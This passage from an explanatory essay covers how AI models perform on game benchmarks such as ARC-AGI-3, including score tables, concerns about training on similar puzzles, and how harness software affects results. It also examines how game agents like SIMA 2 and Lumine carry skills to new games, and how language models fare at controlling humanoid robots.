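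People can solve all the games. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took as its baseline the median number of actions among those who completed a level, which is a fairly demanding standard because it leaves out everyone who failed. In March 2026 the leading AI models scored below 1%. The table shows some later scores, in per cent, from ARC Prize's *Results*, with scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for comparison.

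| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

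The prediction of almost certain failure was out of date for games of this kind by September. The best models also learned quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games.

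Astra kept notes in its own shorthand on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. The weaker agents that played Othello had often ignored their own notes, so ignoring them isn't an inevitable problem with note-taking. Most ARC-AGI-3 games take people only a few minutes, though, so they don't test the years of continual learning that Byrnes had in mind.

Many models lack this ability. Inkling 2 Small solves most of the older puzzles but almost none of the games, so being able to work out a rule from examples isn't enough for a model to explore an unfamiliar world. ARC Prize does not consider Astra generally intelligent, because the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and no element of chance.

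### Whether the games were really new

Such a fast rise could mean that the models had practised on similar games. The foundation's paper describes how this could happen. A developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles like those in a benchmark, then trains it on the solutions that a program has confirmed. After millions of rounds, the practice puzzles cover the possible test puzzles so densely that the model has little need to generalise. The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its first two benchmarks. As evidence, it cites a case in which Gemini 3 called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are the correct colours for ARC puzzles, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

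ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This rule still allows a lot of overlap. Suppose each game needs a 100-line solution and 80 of those lines are the same in both. A joint program would need 120 lines, which is only 40% shorter than 200, so the games would count as distinct.

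Generating thousands of games in the same format might therefore give a model useful practice for the hidden ones, and outsiders can't tell whether any company did this. If one did, its model would resemble AdA, which learned new rules quickly only in the kind of world where it had trained. The model would still have to work out each hidden game for itself, but under Chollet's definition of intelligence its score would count for less because of the practice.

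The games in the other tests are also only partly new. Ying and colleagues keep 90% of their games private, but all their games, public and private, imitate popular ones that a model could have read about. Świechowski and colleagues disguised the names, which removes the most obvious clue but leaves the structure of the game intact.

### What the surrounding software contributes

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the state of the game, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard one, used for every company's models, keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The other uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. At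 the lowest reasoning setting, the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%. ARC Prize's overall table lists no harnesses, but its figure for GPT-6 is close to the results with OpenAI's features.

The choice of harness can change which model comes first. After Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which ARC Prize had measured at only 7.78%, could beat it with OpenAI's latest interface and two additional settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but rules out harnesses that were designed for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

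Astra's 99.9% seems fair by this standard. People don't forget their reasoning after every move, so letting the model keep its reasoning makes the comparison more equal. The objection that engineers had written special software for each game doesn't apply either.

Other software can make the comparison between models and human players less equal. In one experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs while it played, but the human players had no such tools. In a game with mazes, guards and patrols, Astra wrote a route-finder, then added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols move. Because Astra built these tools itself, their quality is evidence of its ability. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates the rules and some sample play into a Python program, and a conventional planner uses the program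 to choose moves. The model contributes its understanding of the rules, but much of the strategic depth comes from the planner.

Results also depend on the controls a model is given, just as GPT-5.6 Sol's Craftax scores depended on how the game was displayed. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which four agents using Google's Gemini 4 Argon defeated the Ender Dragon, the final opponent in Minecraft, after about 27 hours. This is within the tens of hours that Togelius and colleagues would allow. But it was a single run on the Easy setting, in a game that people have written about extensively. The agents also played by writing 2,783 programs that controlled their characters through a library of ready-made commands, rather than by using a keyboard and mouse.

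Most of these tests also give the model unlimited time to think. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on four game benchmarks fell from 52.1 to 17.6 when the games kept running while it thought. In another test, GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 96.37% on ARC-AGI-3, took about 19 seconds per response. It beat a faster decision model in five of six types of game when the games paused, but when they didn't, it scored 1.51 out of 100, compared with 13.51 for the faster model.

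None of these results meets the test that Togelius and colleagues set, which covers commercial games of every kind, many of them fast-paced. Language models can now learn some unfamiliar games as efficiently as people, but the evidence comes from short, turn-based games with few controls.

### Models that combine pretraining with play

Further training on recordings of people playing can make a pretrained model faster and more skilful with the controls. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a lightweight version of Gemini, mostly on human play from seven commercial games and three research environments. The agent sees only the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. The team mixed ordinary Gemini training data with the recordings and found this crucial for preserving the model's ability to converse, reason and understand images.

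The team then tested the agent in games absent from the recordings. One was Minecraft. Gemini's pretraining had already covered the names and appearance of things in that game, and practice in other games had taught the agent how to move and use tools. Another was ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024 and therefore less likely to feature much in Gemini's pretraining. The team reports that SIMA 2 generalised well to new environments. It could also keep learning in them without human recordings, because other Gemini models set it tasks and judged its attempts. ASKA is partly familiar, though, because it involves gathering, crafting, building and fighting, like many of the training games.

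Game-TARS, also from 2025, likewise trains a single model on many different games, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned from each. ByteDance's agent Lumine is easier to interpret because nearly all the gameplay it was trained on came from one game.

#### What Lumine carried over

ByteDance researchers trained Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model from Alibaba, on recordings of the fantasy adventure game Genshin Impact. According to *Lumine* (2025), they used 1,731 hours of ordinary play, 200 hours with written instructions and 15 hours with written reasoning. The agent processes five screen images a second and can issue 30 actions a second. It completed the first act of the story in 56 minutes, compared with an average of 78 minutes for new players and 53 for experts.

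The researchers then had Lumine play three other games with no further training.

| Game | Compared with Genshin Impact | Lumine | New human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuthering Waves, first two missions | Similar controls and combat | 107 minutes | 101 minutes |
| Honkai: Star Rail, first chapter | Turn-based combat, no jumping | 7 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Black Myth: Wukong | Realistic graphics, much harder combat | Could not finish longer tasks | – |

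The human times for the new games come from only five players, all experienced with games in general. Lumine still took only slightly longer than they did in Wuthering Waves. The training data for Qwen2-VL, the model Lumine was built on, probably included nothing about that game because it was collected before the game came out. Lumine got its ability to read on-screen instructions and recognise objects from Qwen2-VL, and learned to steer, fight and use menus from the gameplay it was trained on.

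Lumine's mistakes also show what it had learned from Genshin Impact. In Wuthering Waves, it called monsters and characters by their Genshin names. In Honkai: Star Rail, it kept trying to jump across gaps, although the game has no jumping. It got through many fights partly because some keys had similar functions to those in Genshin. It never learned that certain attacks require the player to choose a target, and it won the chapter's final battle only after lowering the difficulty. In Black Myth: Wukong, where the health display disappears during exploration, it often mistook gameplay for a cutscene and waited for it to end.

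This transfer was better than that of any of the game agents trained from scratch, but performance still declined as the new games became less similar to the old one. A controlled study that Luo and colleagues describe found the same pattern across 120 combinations of data volume, variety of game worlds and model size. Early in game training, the models learned to use the interface, which helped them in many kinds of world. Later they learned more about particular worlds, which helped only in those and similar worlds. Training on a greater variety of worlds improved performance in related worlds but made little difference in very different ones.

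### Controlling a humanoid robot

Controlling a robot's body is less like working with text than playing most games is. Anthropic found in experiments that language models could not control a humanoid robot without a controller already trained to move it, although newer models had made real gains.

As with games, results depend on the software between the model and the world. The models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and object-handling tasks when they had simple orientation tools or supervised a trained controller. With such a controller, the language model can use its general knowledge to decide where to go and what to pick up, while the controller handles balance and movement. The article *Robot-Use Agents* adds that language models are slow to issue commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems,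 which matters most where a mistake could hurt someone.
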